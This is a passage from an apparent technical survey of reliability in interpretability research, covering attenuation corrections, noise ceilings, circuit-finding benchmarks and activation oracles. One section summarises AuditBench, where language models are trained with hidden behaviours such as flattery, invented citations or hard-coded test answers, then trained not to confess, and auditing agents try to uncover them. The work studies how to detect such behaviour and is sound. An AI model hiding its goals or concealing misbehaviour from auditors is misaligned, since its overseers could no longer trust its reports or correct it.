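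In both cases the remedy is to take the two scores from different replicates. For example, the simulation score can come from one draw of passages and its explanation, and the detection score from another draw and its explanation.

### Why separate seeds are not enough

Separate replicates fix the numerator. Li and Ni prove that the denominator can still ruin the estimate.

The exact distribution of the estimated ICC gives the probability that the denominator is unusable. An estimate is zero or negative whenever the F variable from the earlier section exceeds 1 / (1 − ρ). With 50 units, three replicates per unit and a true reliability of 0.2 for the replicates' average, this happens about 19% of the time. When a correction uses two such reliabilities, exactly one estimate is negative in nearly a third of studies, and the formula then contains the square root of a negative number. With 500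 units, a single estimate is negative only about 0.2% of the time.

Suppose she discards those cases and keeps only the studies in which both estimates are positive. The mean squared error is still infinite, for the following reasons:

1. The square of the corrected correlation is the squared observed correlation divided by both estimated reliabilities. The second reliability is below 1, so dividing by it can only make the result larger. We can therefore ignore it and look for a lower bound using the first reliability alone.
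2. With separate seeds, the observed correlation carries no information about the error in that reliability. The average of the ratio is then the average squared correlation times the average of 1/ρ̂, where ρ̂ is the estimated reliability.
3. Nothing stops ρ̂ from landing just above zero. Suppose that near zero it falls in any interval with a probability equal to the interval's width. It lands between 0.05 and 0.10 with probability 0.05, and there 1/ρ̂ is at least 10, so this interval adds at least 0.5 to the average. It lands between 0.025 and 0.05 with probability 0.025, and there 1/ρ̂ is at least 20, which adds at least another 0.5. Each further halving adds at least 0.5 again, and the halving never ends, so the average of 1/ρ̂ is infinite.
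4. The true correlation lies between −1 and 1. If the average square of the estimate is infinite, so is its average squared distance from the truth.

The proof doesn't require normally distributed noise. But its result matters less in practice than the word "infinite" suggests, because the infinity comes from rare estimates that produce corrected correlations of 40 or 4,000, which any researcher would throw out. These estimates also become exponentially rarer as the number of units grows.

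The less extreme errors are more dangerous because they look plausible. Li and Ni simulated 50 units with a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2. They set corrected correlations below −1 to −1 and those above 1 to 1. This made the mean squared error finite, but it was still 0.52, more than four times the uncorrected correlation's error of 0.12.

### Correcting only after a test

Li and Ni propose a rule that corrects only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then corrects cautiously. For N units and K replicates, it works as follows:

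1. For each score, compute the ratio MSB / MSW and the estimated reliability, 1 − MSW / MSB.
2. Compare the ratio with the value it would exceed only 10% of the time if the true reliability were zero. If either score falls short, return the observed correlation and mark it as uncorrected.
3. For each score that passes, compute an upper confidence bound on the reliability, u = 1 − (1 − estimate) / q, where q is the value that an F variable with N(K − 1) and N − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds 10% of the time.
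4. Check whether units with higher scores also have more (or less) noise. If this rank correlation is beyond 0.5 in either direction, compute a second bound by resampling the units, and use the larger one.
5. If the observed correlation comes from a different number of replicates, convert the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula.
6. Divide the observed correlation by √(u_x × u_y), and cut the result back to the range from −1 to 1.

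For example, with 50 features scored on three draws each, the ratio must exceed 1.357, which corresponds to an estimated reliability of 0.26, and q is 1.392. If both scores have an estimated reliability of 0.5, each upper bound is 1 − 0.5 / 1.392 = 0.64. An observed correlation of 0.30 then becomes 0.30 / 0.64 = 0.47, while the textbook correction would give 0.60. If either estimate were 0.2, the rule would leave the correlation at 0.30. At this sample size, the rule can multiply a correlation by at most 2.12.

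These are mean squared errors from the simulations. The true correlation is 0.4 unless the table gives another value, and the average of three replicates always has a reliability of 0.2.

| Setting | Uncorrected | Textbook, cut to ±1 | Li and Ni's rule | Share left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 50 units, true correlation 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 86% |
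| 100 units | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 units | 0.105 | 0.07 | 0.048 | 12% |

With 500 units, the rule more than halves the squared error. The typical error falls from 0.32 to 0.22, which is still large for a true correlation of 0.4.

With 50 units, the rule is safe mostly because it leaves the correlation uncorrected. The uncorrected correlation averages about 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, so a researcher who reported it as evidence of a weak relation would be badly wrong. When the true correlation is 0.8, leaving it uncorrected leads to a large error. Another method, which uses simulation to pick a minimum value for the reliabilities, had an error of 0.29 in that setting. But when the true correlation was 0, that method had an error of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for the rule. The best choice therefore depends on the true correlation, which the researcher doesn't know.

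An interval would make the lack of information more obvious. Li and Ni tried one that allows for errors in the reliabilities. At a reliability of 0.2, its average width was about 1.9, when the full range of a correlation, from −1 to 1, is only 2.

The limits on the size of the correction hold for any data, but the test's 10% error rate and the coverage of the upper bounds assume that the target values and the noise are normally distributed and that every unit has the same noise variance. In the simulations, heavy-tailed noise did no harm, but when noise rose strongly with the score, bounds meant to cover the true reliability 90% of the time did so only 79% to 84% of the time. Step 4 is meant to catch such cases. Explanation scores might be among them, since a feature that scores close to the maximum has little room to vary.

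For a real example, Li and Ni returned to all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images. They took EL2N from one seed, dynamic uncertainty from a second, and the reliabilities from two other seeds. The rule raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. The true value is unknown, so they repeated the textbook correction with the four seeds in each of the 12 possible arrangements and got values from 0.89 to 0.98.

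That range is surprisingly wide, since chance would move the result by only about 0.01 if the scores of the 50,000 images were independent. They are not, because each training run produces the scores of all the images, so adding images does not make up for having only four runs. Similarly, if draws affect many features together, a study of explanation scores with thousands of features but only five draws may estimate its reliabilities less precisely than the F distribution implies.

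The rule would not allow a correction in the example at the start of this section, because the estimated ICC for simulation scores on Pythia was negative and would fail the test in step 2.

### Low reliability that is not noise

Sometimes a reliability is close to zero because the researcher compared the wrong things. Li and Ni trained an image network, ResNet-18, from three seeds. For each dimension of the activation vector just before the output layer, they correlated its values under two seeds across the CIFAR-100 test images. The average correlation was 0.003.

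Dimension 7 in one network need not match dimension 7 in another. The output layer takes weighted sums of these activations, so rotating the activations and rotating the weights to compensate leaves the predictions almost unchanged. Li and Ni therefore searched for the rotation or reflection that best maps one network's activations onto another's, a method called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. They fitted it on half of the test images and measured the agreement on the other half, where the average correlation rose to 0.813.

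The separate halves matter because a rotation in hundreds of dimensions can fit some noise. Li and Ni also checked quantities that no rotation can change. The distances between pairs of images agreed across seeds at 0.823.

Dividing by a reliability of 0.003 would have treated a difference in coordinates as random error. Averaging the three networks dimension by dimension would have been just as wrong, because it mixes unrelated quantities. The 0.813 after alignment is evidence that the networks arrange the images similarly, but not that any individual neuron has a counterpart in another network. To credit the similarity to training, the researcher would also need the same figure for untrained networks, because networks given the same images might arrange them similarly even without training.

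The alignment should allow exactly the changes that are arbitrary. Allowing rotations would be too permissive for SAE latents, because rotated latents would generally no longer be sparse. Song and colleagues use one-to-one matching, which allows only reordering of the latents and is closer to what training leaves arbitrary.

### Attention heads

Interpretability studies often relate a property of a component to the effect of removing it, and the two measurements can differ greatly in reliability. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) studied such a case in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*. An attention head's output at each position is a weighted sum of value vectors from that position and earlier ones. Their structural statistic is the cosine similarity between a head's output and the value vector from the same position. Their intervention deletes the part of the output that points in the direction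 of that value vector, in one head at a time, and records how much worse the model predicts text.

They measured both quantities on two separate sets of 64 documents and correlated the two sets of results across heads. The last column divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities:

| Model | Heads | Reliability of statistic | Reliability of effect | Observed correlation | Adjusted |
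|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.997 | 0.795 | 0.462 | 0.519 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 0.994 | 0.419 | 0.149 | 0.231 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 0.991 | 0.531 | −0.025 | −0.034 |

The structural statistic has almost no noise, so nearly all the attenuation in the correlation comes from noise in the measured effect of intervening. A researcher who checked only the statistic's reliability would not have detected the attenuation.

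For Pythia-160M, the adjustment gives 0.149 / √(0.419 × 0.994) = 0.149 / 0.645 = 0.231. The 0.149 is a correlation between averages over all 128 documents, but each reliability describes a measurement on only 64. The full averages are less noisy, so using the half-sample reliabilities corrects for too much noise. Basavaraj and Kumar therefore call the result a diagnostic rather than an estimate.

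The Spearman–Brown formula estimates full-sample reliability from half-sample reliability. It raises the reliability of the effect from 0.419 to 2 × 0.419 / 1.419, or 0.59, and that of the statistic to 0.997. The corrected correlation is then 0.149 / √(0.59 × 0.997), or 0.19. The same method gives 0.49 for GPT-2 and −0.03 for Pythia-410M. These values are still approximations, because the study used rank correlations and the attenuation formula is for ordinary ones. The adjustment also makes the study's classifications look a little harsh. Basavaraj and Kumar classify the effect in Pythia-410M as "attenuated" because its half-sample reliability is below 0.6, but the reliability of the averages they used is about 0.69.

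Li and Ni's rule would allow a correction here, since both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and the corrected correlation would be about 0.18. Errors shared between the statistic and the effect are not a serious concern either, because the statistic has so little error that even perfectly correlated errors would add less than 0.05 by the formula above.

So the correction works reasonably well in this case but makes little difference. It moves the Pythia-160M correlation by about 0.04, while the margin of error with 144 heads is about ±0.16. Changes in procedure seem to matter more. The study also correlated the effect with a second statistic, which subtracts the head's similarity to value vectors from earlier positions. This correlation was 0.487 in an earlier run on Pythia-160M and 0.189 in the current run, after several parts of the protocol had changed. A reliability coefficient computed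 within a single run could not have revealed this difference.

The reliabilities are more useful for ruling out noise as an explanation. If the true correlation in Pythia-410M were 0.49, as in GPT-2, noise would reduce it only to about 0.41. The observed value is −0.025, with a margin of about ±0.10, so the two models differ under this protocol. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same reasoning to study language models whose answers change when irrelevant text is added to a question. The questions affected in one model were almost unrelated to those affected in another. On one benchmark, noise would have multiplied a true correlation by at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more. This argument requires only a rough lower limit on the reliabilities and does not divide by them.

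### Estimating a noise ceiling

Researchers who use a model's activations to predict brain recordings face a similar decision. They often divide each model's correlation with the recordings by the noise ceiling, which also has to be estimated. If that estimate is too low, the corrected correlation will be too high.

Maier and colleagues analysed five common estimators of the ceiling. The first two estimate it for the average of all trials, and the other three for a single trial. A trial is one recording of the responses to a set of stimuli, and the trials can come from one person or from different people.

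| Estimator | Calculation | If every trial has the same signal | If the signal differs between trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half | correlate the averages of two random halves, apply Spearman–Brown, take the square root | accurate | too low, but less so with more trials |
| Across-trial variance | estimate the noise from disagreement between trials and subtract it | accurate | too low, but less so with more trials |
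| Leave-one-out correlation | correlate one trial with the average of the others | too low, but less so with more trials | too low, however many trials |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | correlate one trial with the average of all, itself included | usually too high, but less so with more trials | too low with enough trials |
| Leave-one-out prediction | predict one trial from all the others, then extrapolate to more trials | too low | too low in practice |

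Suppose the signal is the same in all five trials, and signal and noise both have variance 1. The true ceiling on the correlation with one trial is √(1/2), or 0.71. Leave-one-out correlation gives 0.63, which is too low because the average of the other four trials still contains noise. Trial-to-mean correlation gives 0.77, which is too high because the average includes the trial's own noise.

The bracket fails when trials come from different people, whose brains respond differently to the same film. A model can learn a separate mapping for each person and so predict these differences, but the estimators treat them as noise. For the average of n trials, the split-half and across-trial estimators then give about

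√((A − D/n) / (A + S/n))

where A is the variance of the average signal over time, D measures how much the signals differ between people, and S is the noise variance. The true ceiling has A alone in the numerator. With A = 1, D = 0.8, S = 1 and four people, the true ceiling is 0.89 and the estimate is 0.80. A model that correlates with the average recording at 0.72 reaches 81% of the true ceiling, but 90% of the estimated one. With sixteen people the two ceilings are 0.97 and 0.95.

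The estimates can also be too high. With weak signals and short recordings, the estimated signal variance is sometimes negative. Researchers set negative estimates to zero but keep those that are too large by chance, which raises the average. Noise shared between trials, such as a slow drift in the scanner, raises the estimates from all five estimators because it adds to the estimated signal variance.

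A researcher also can't tell from the recordings alone how far off the ceiling is. Maier and colleagues point out that simulations with different true ceilings can produce the same estimates. For averaged responses, the true ceiling could be anywhere between the across-trial estimate and 1, depending on how much the signals differ. Explanation scores averaged over several corpora would have the same ambiguity, because some features are specific to one domain.

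Researchers can also misuse a correct reliability estimate by forgetting to take its square root when they calculate the highest correlation a model can reach. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives this limit from the best possible predictor, which always returns the average response to a stimulus. This predictor explains a share of the variance equal to the reliability R and correlates with the data at √R.

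*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examines how well one can predict which problems a language model will get better at through further training. It compares correlations with a ceiling of about 0.89, and explained variance with the square of that ceiling, R, which is about 0.79. A predictor with a correlation of 0.5 reaches 0.5 / 0.89, or 56%, of the highest possible correlation, and captures 0.5² / 0.79, or 32%, of the explainable variance. A reader who mistook the first figure for the second would think that the predictor captures more than half of the explainable variance.

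The researcher must also decide which sources of noise to correct for. Re Depaolini and Hasson lowered their ceiling to allow for variation between training runs as well as between human raters. That makes sense for judging a type of network, because its predictions could be averaged over many runs. But if the researcher is judging one trained network, the peculiarities of its training run are real errors, and correcting for them would make the network look more accurate than it is.

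When only a lower limit on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. For the model in the four-person example, the interval is 0.72 to 0.90, which includes the correct value of 0.81.

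## Whether tests on models with known answers carry over to ordinary models

Researchers know more about a model when they build more of it themselves, but it then resembles the models people use less closely. A researcher who computes every weight from a program knows the whole circuit. If she instead fine-tunes a language model to hide a secret, she knows the secret but not how the model stores it, and with an ordinary language model she doesn't know in advance what is stored or how.

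Supporters of artificial tests argue that nobody should trust an instrument on hard cases if it fails on easy ones. Sceptics reply that both success and failure may depend on how researchers built the known answer into the test, as with SAEs tuned to one synthetic benchmark.

### Transformers compiled from programs

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a program written in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The weights are not trained, so the program determines the circuit exactly.

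The resulting networks are very unusual. Most of their weights and activations are zero, no features overlap in the same space, and the task uses only a small part of the activations (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues 2024, *InterpBench*). A circuit-finding algorithm could do well on such a network just by detecting which components do anything.

InterpBench keeps Tracr's programs but trains new networks to carry them out. It assigns each step of a program to a component of the network. Training then uses the swap described earlier, in which a component's activation is copied from one input to another. InterpBench makes the same swap in the program and the network, and penalises the network if its output differs from the program's.

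This penalty is not enough, because it never touches the components outside the circuit. Take an invented network that should compute 3x + 2 and adds up three components:

A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x

Only A is supposed to be in the circuit. For x = 2 the output is 8, which is right. If we copy in A from a run with x = 5, the output is 17, which is also right. But if we copy in B from that run instead, the output becomes 11, although B should not matter. This happens because B and C both depend on the input and normally cancel each other out.

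Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for swaps outside the circuit that change the output. They trained each network until it passed both kinds of swap test on every validation input. The collection has 86 networks. 85 come from programs, and one implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

Gupta and colleagues concede that even these planted circuits may not be entirely correct. The second penalty stops components outside the circuit from varying with the input, but they can still contribute a constant. When Gupta and colleagues replaced these components with their average activations, the output did not change, but replacing them with zeros did have an effect. They also note that many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

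### Which circuit finders did well

A circuit finder gives each connection (edge) a score. Gupta and colleagues used AUC to grade how well these scores separate edges in the true circuit from the rest. They tested five methods on 16 networks:

- ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough.
- Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour. One version masks components and another masks edges.
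- Edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient estimate from the earlier circuit experiments, took part both in its plain form and in the refined form that averages gradients, called EAP with integrated gradients.

ACDC was significantly better than every method except EAP with integrated gradients, and plain EAP did poorly. A randomly chosen ACDC result was better than one from the component version of subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, using circuits that humans had worked out, did not establish which of these two methods was better.

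Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between EAP with integrated gradients and ACDC, and concluded that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC. That doesn't follow, because a comparison on 16 networks could easily miss a moderate difference.

A bigger problem is that the training may have affected the results. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they trained the networks until every swap passed. Plain EAP and subnetwork probing both rely on gradients, so their poor results may come from how the circuit was planted.

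There is some evidence that InterpBench networks are realistic. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled networks, InterpBench networks and normally trained networks for the same tasks, then removed the components ACDC had rejected and measured accuracy. Across ACDC's thresholds, the InterpBench networks' accuracy was closer than the compiled networks' to that of the normally trained ones. The distribution of their weights in one layer also looked much more natural than that of the compiled networks. But the normally trained networks were also tiny and each performed a single algorithmic task, so this comparison provides little evidence about language models.

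### The same methods on a planted circuit and on language models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested circuit finders on four ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It also tested them on a fifth network, trained in the style of InterpBench to contain a known circuit for identifying indirect objects. The benchmark's four tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

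For the ordinary models there is no answer key, so the benchmark measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Let m be the model's preference for the correct answer over the answer to an altered prompt. A circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m of the circuit − m with every component replaced) / (m of the full model − m with every component replaced)

If these three values of m are 2, −4 and 4, then f = 6/8, or 0.75. The benchmark computes f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, so it is higher when circuits outperform the full model on the task. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so any departure from the full model's behaviour increases it.

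Large circuits account for most of both areas. If a method's circuits recovered nothing until they contained a tenth of the edges, and everything from then on, its CMD would be only about 0.07. A very low CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a small circuit.

These are the results for indirect objects. "Replaced by" refers to what the method substitutes for an edge's value while searching.

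| Method | Known circuit, AUC | GPT-2, CMD | Qwen, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, replaced by the mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, replaced by a learned value | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replaced by the altered prompt's value | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
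| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Whole components, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Whole components, plain gradients | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Higher is better in the first column of numbers, and lower is better in the other two. One method, EAP with integrated gradients over activations, ranks at or near the top on every measure. The rankings differ most for exact edge patching, which measures each edge's effect directly. It is the best method on GPT-2 but the worst on the known circuit, where it does much worse than random.

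Exact patching is slow, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that it scored poorly because they ran it on fewer examples. Too few examples would add noise, but noise should pull the AUC towards 0.5. An AUC of 0.28 means that the method usually ranked true edges below false ones, which suggests a systematic cause.

We can turn the table into rank correlations across the ten methods, leaving out the random scores. Positive values mean that the same methods do well in both places:

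| Comparison | All ten methods | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Known circuit and GPT-2 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Known circuit and Qwen | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 and Qwen | 0.47 | 0.89 |

With all ten methods, the two ordinary models agree with each other less than the known circuit agrees with Qwen. Without exact patching, the ordinary models agree closely with each other, and the known circuit agrees less with both. With so few methods, a correlation must be about 0.65 or 0.7 to be distinguishable from zero, so the table cannot show how well results transfer in general.

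The comparison also changes two things at once, the network and the score. With EAP, replacing an edge's value with the mean gives a slightly better AUC on the known circuit than replacing it with the altered prompt's value, but a far worse CMD on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues expected the second result, because CMD uses values from altered prompts and so gives better scores to methods that do the same. Computing CMD on the known-circuit network as well would show whether the disagreement comes from the artificial network or from CMD. If CMD disagreed with the known circuit even there, a good CMD on GPT-2 would be poor evidence of a correct circuit.

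The two tests with planted circuits don't fully agree either. Plain EAP did badly on the InterpBench networks, but on MIB's known circuit it did about as well as the versions with integrated gradients.

### Newer methods and causal variables

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new circuit-finding methods from three teams, submitted to a workshop task that invited researchers to beat these results. One team averaged the edge scores of several methods and got the best CPR on GPT-2, 2.43 compared with 2.30 for exact patching. Another resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples. Its CMD was among the lowest on most tasks, which suggests that dropping such edges can make a circuit more faithful. But its CMD on Llama's multiple-choice questions was 0.45, compared with as low as 0.09 for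 the basic methods, perhaps because that task has only 110 training examples.

A third method scores whole paths through the network. On the indirect-object task, its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen, so success on one ordinary model doesn't guarantee success on another, even for the same task. Arad and colleagues list no known-circuit score for any of the new methods. The progress is therefore in faithfulness, and it is an open question whether the new methods also find true edges more often.

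MIB's second track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the country a city is in. Researchers swap the part of the activation that is supposed to hold the variable and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions for the variable from labelled examples, generally did best. SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons.

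In this track, the answer key for two-digit addition is a guess. The benchmark tests whether methods can find a variable that records whether to carry the one, and every method performed at chance on Gemma. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have no such variable, in which case there was nothing for the methods to find. In a network with a planted carry variable, the same result would clearly have been a failure of the methods.

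### Language models with a planted behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, moved to full-sized language models. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

- With transcripts, the model imitates thousands of conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour.
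- With documents, the model trains on 40,000 invented reports that describe it as having the behaviour.

They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. The milder method trains the model to imitate replies that reveal nothing. The stronger one, called KTO, also penalises replies that confess. With four combinations of training methods for each of 14 behaviours, there are 56 models.

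The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each condition, it could chat with the model it was investigating and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool | Success |
|---|---|
| Text completion, many prompts generated automatically | 58.0% |
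| Having the model write the user's messages, prompts generated automatically | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the reply, prompts generated automatically | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, used by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads activations. The five tools that do are SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which translates intermediate activations into predicted words), and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Their average effect depended on how the behaviour was planted:

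| Planted with | Training against confession | Change from chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that tools which help on easy models often hurt on harder ones. The tools clearly don't help on the harder models, but it is less certain that they hurt. Each combination has only 14 models and 224 attempts per tool, so the chat-only rate alone can have a standard error of about 3 points.

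The tools were tuned on 12 models covering six of the behaviours, all with the milder training, which may partly explain why the gains did not extend to the models trained with KTO. The main example of SAEs helping also comes from one of those 12 models. The agent discovered that model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with SAEs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone and 14 of 16 with activation oracles.

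Text completion also worked best on models that had trained on documents, succeeding 87% of the time after the milder training and 83% after KTO. These models had learned the behaviour from text, and asking them to continue text leads them to reproduce it. The tool may be detecting how a model learned the behaviour, which would not help with a behaviour that emerged from ordinary training.

The score depends on the agent as well as the tool, so it is hard to say whether the tools rank as they do in simpler settings. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that look informative when tested alone often fail to help the agent. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the test cases, the SAE correctly showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. SAEs gave little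 benefit overall, as in MIB's second track, but here the reason may be how the agent used them.

The answer key is also incomplete, because Llama had quirks before anyone planted any, and an agent that finds one of these original quirks gets no credit. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning leaves easily read traces in activations. If so, even the hardest of the 56 models may be easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour developed gradually.

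### Confidence in activation oracles

An activation oracle answers in plain sentences, without indicating how certain it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested five ways of getting a confidence score, using models fine-tuned to hint at one of 20 secret words without ever writing it.

The researcher sends such a model a prompt like "Hint me" and records its activations at the last ten tokens. She then gives the oracle its own prompt, with ten placeholders followed by a question about the secret word. At each placeholder, the oracle's activation r becomes

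r + (length of r) × (h / length of h)

where h is the recorded activation. The oracle never receives the other model's text. Without the recorded activations, its input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on 6,000 questions each. They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If an oracle is 85% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are correct, the gap is 0.25. They also computed how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, again as an AUC. The ranges cover the four oracles:

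| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 20 candidate words | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the written answer | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

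The confidence number an oracle writes is useless, as one oracle wrote "100" for essentially every answer although only 22% were correct. Scoring the candidate words works best, partly because free answers put probability on generic words like "secret" and "password". Almost all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 candidate words, and on those questions scoring the candidates found the right word 32% to 48% of the time.

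By AUC, the best and worst of the five methods are the same on all four oracles, but the order of the middle three changes, although Torrielli and colleagues state that the whole order stays the same. Agreement among samples has a higher AUC than the probability of the answer on two oracles and a lower one on the other two.

The best method requires a list of possible answers, which someone looking for an unknown objective does not have. Torrielli and colleagues also used known answers to choose which layer to read for three of the oracles, picking the one that gave the highest accuracy. In the largest Qwen model, reading at half the depth gave 6% accuracy, barely above chance, while reading at three quarters gave 41%. An auditor without known answers might choose the wrong layer and not find out.

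They also tested whether calibration transfers to new secrets. They fitted a logistic curve that turns raw confidence into a probability, using either half of all the answers or all the answers for ten of the words. These are the calibration errors for the smaller Qwen oracle, before and after this correction:

| Source of the confidence | Tested on the same words | Tested on ten new words |
|---|---|---|
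| Candidate words | 0.08 → 0.02 | 0.08 → 0.04 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.26 → 0.02 | 0.17 → 0.13 |
| Written number | 0.58 → 0.01 | 0.69 → 0.22 |

On the same words, every method looks very well calibrated. The written number's error is 0.01 because the correction replaces a nearly constant confidence with the average accuracy, which doesn't help identify which answers are right. On new words the correction helps much less, and it makes calibration worse for agreement among samples. This is only one split of 20 words, but only the secret changes. Applying the correction to a different kind of hidden fact, or to an ordinary model, would require a much larger extrapolation.

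A simpler adjustment did carry over. The sampling temperature was set so that average agreement matched accuracy on five words, and this brought the error on the remaining words close to the best available.

### Probes as a substitute for the truth

An ordinary model has no known answer to check a measurement against, but a researcher can use a second instrument instead. In causal probing, a researcher uses a probe to edit a property in a model's activations and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used a second instrument in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* to test whether the edit does what it should.

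They used BERT and sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". The edit should change the number of the subject from singular to plural and leave the number of the nearby noun ("keys") alone. To check this, they trained separate validation probes for both properties on different sentences. They defined three scores:

- Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's prediction after the edit and the intended one. If the edit should produce a plural and the probe gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the edit should erase the property, the intended prediction is 50/50, and the distance is doubled so that completeness still runs from 0 to 1.
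- Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the prediction for the other property, as a share of the largest possible change.
- Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS / (C + S).

This "reliability" is closer to validity, as judged by the validation probes, and does not measure repeatability. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0.

In BERT's last layer, the best settings of each method gave:

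| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, changes the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, changes the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, changes the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, changes the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, erases the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
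| RLACE | Linear, erases the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

In layers 1 to 9, the three nonlinear methods were the most reliable, and AlterRep led only in layers 10 to 12. The erasing methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues concluded that linear edits are better in later layers and nonlinear ones in earlier layers. In the version published a year later, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) changed their recommendation for later layers, concluding that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable.

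The scores depend on the validation probes being right. As a precaution, Canby and colleagues trained these probes on data in which the two properties were unrelated, and they found that linear and nonlinear validation probes ranked the methods in the same order. But all the probes were trained on the same model's activations, so they may share errors. Suppose both the editing probe and the validation probe read some correlate of the subject's number, and BERT uses something else to choose the verb. The edit would change the correlate and the validation probe would register a complete success, even though the representation BERT uses had not changed.

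BERT's behaviour provides an independent check. Before the edit, it picked the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep reduced this by nearly 100 points at most settings. Random damage would leave BERT right about half the time, since there are only two forms, so picking the wrong one almost every time means that the edit reversed the grammatical number BERT uses. But Canby and colleagues made this check only in the last layer, so the evidence that nonlinear edits do better in layers 1 to 9 comes only from validation probes. Nonlinear edits work by searching for small changes that alter a probe's prediction, and changes that alter one probe's prediction might well alter another's.

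The low scores of the erasing methods have a similar weakness. Every sentence has a singular or plural subject, so the validation probes never saw activations like the erased ones during training. They may still predict a number confidently from these activations even if the property is gone. Canby and colleagues raise this possibility, but they treat it as a flaw in the idea of erasing a property, not in their probes.

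### Which results transfer

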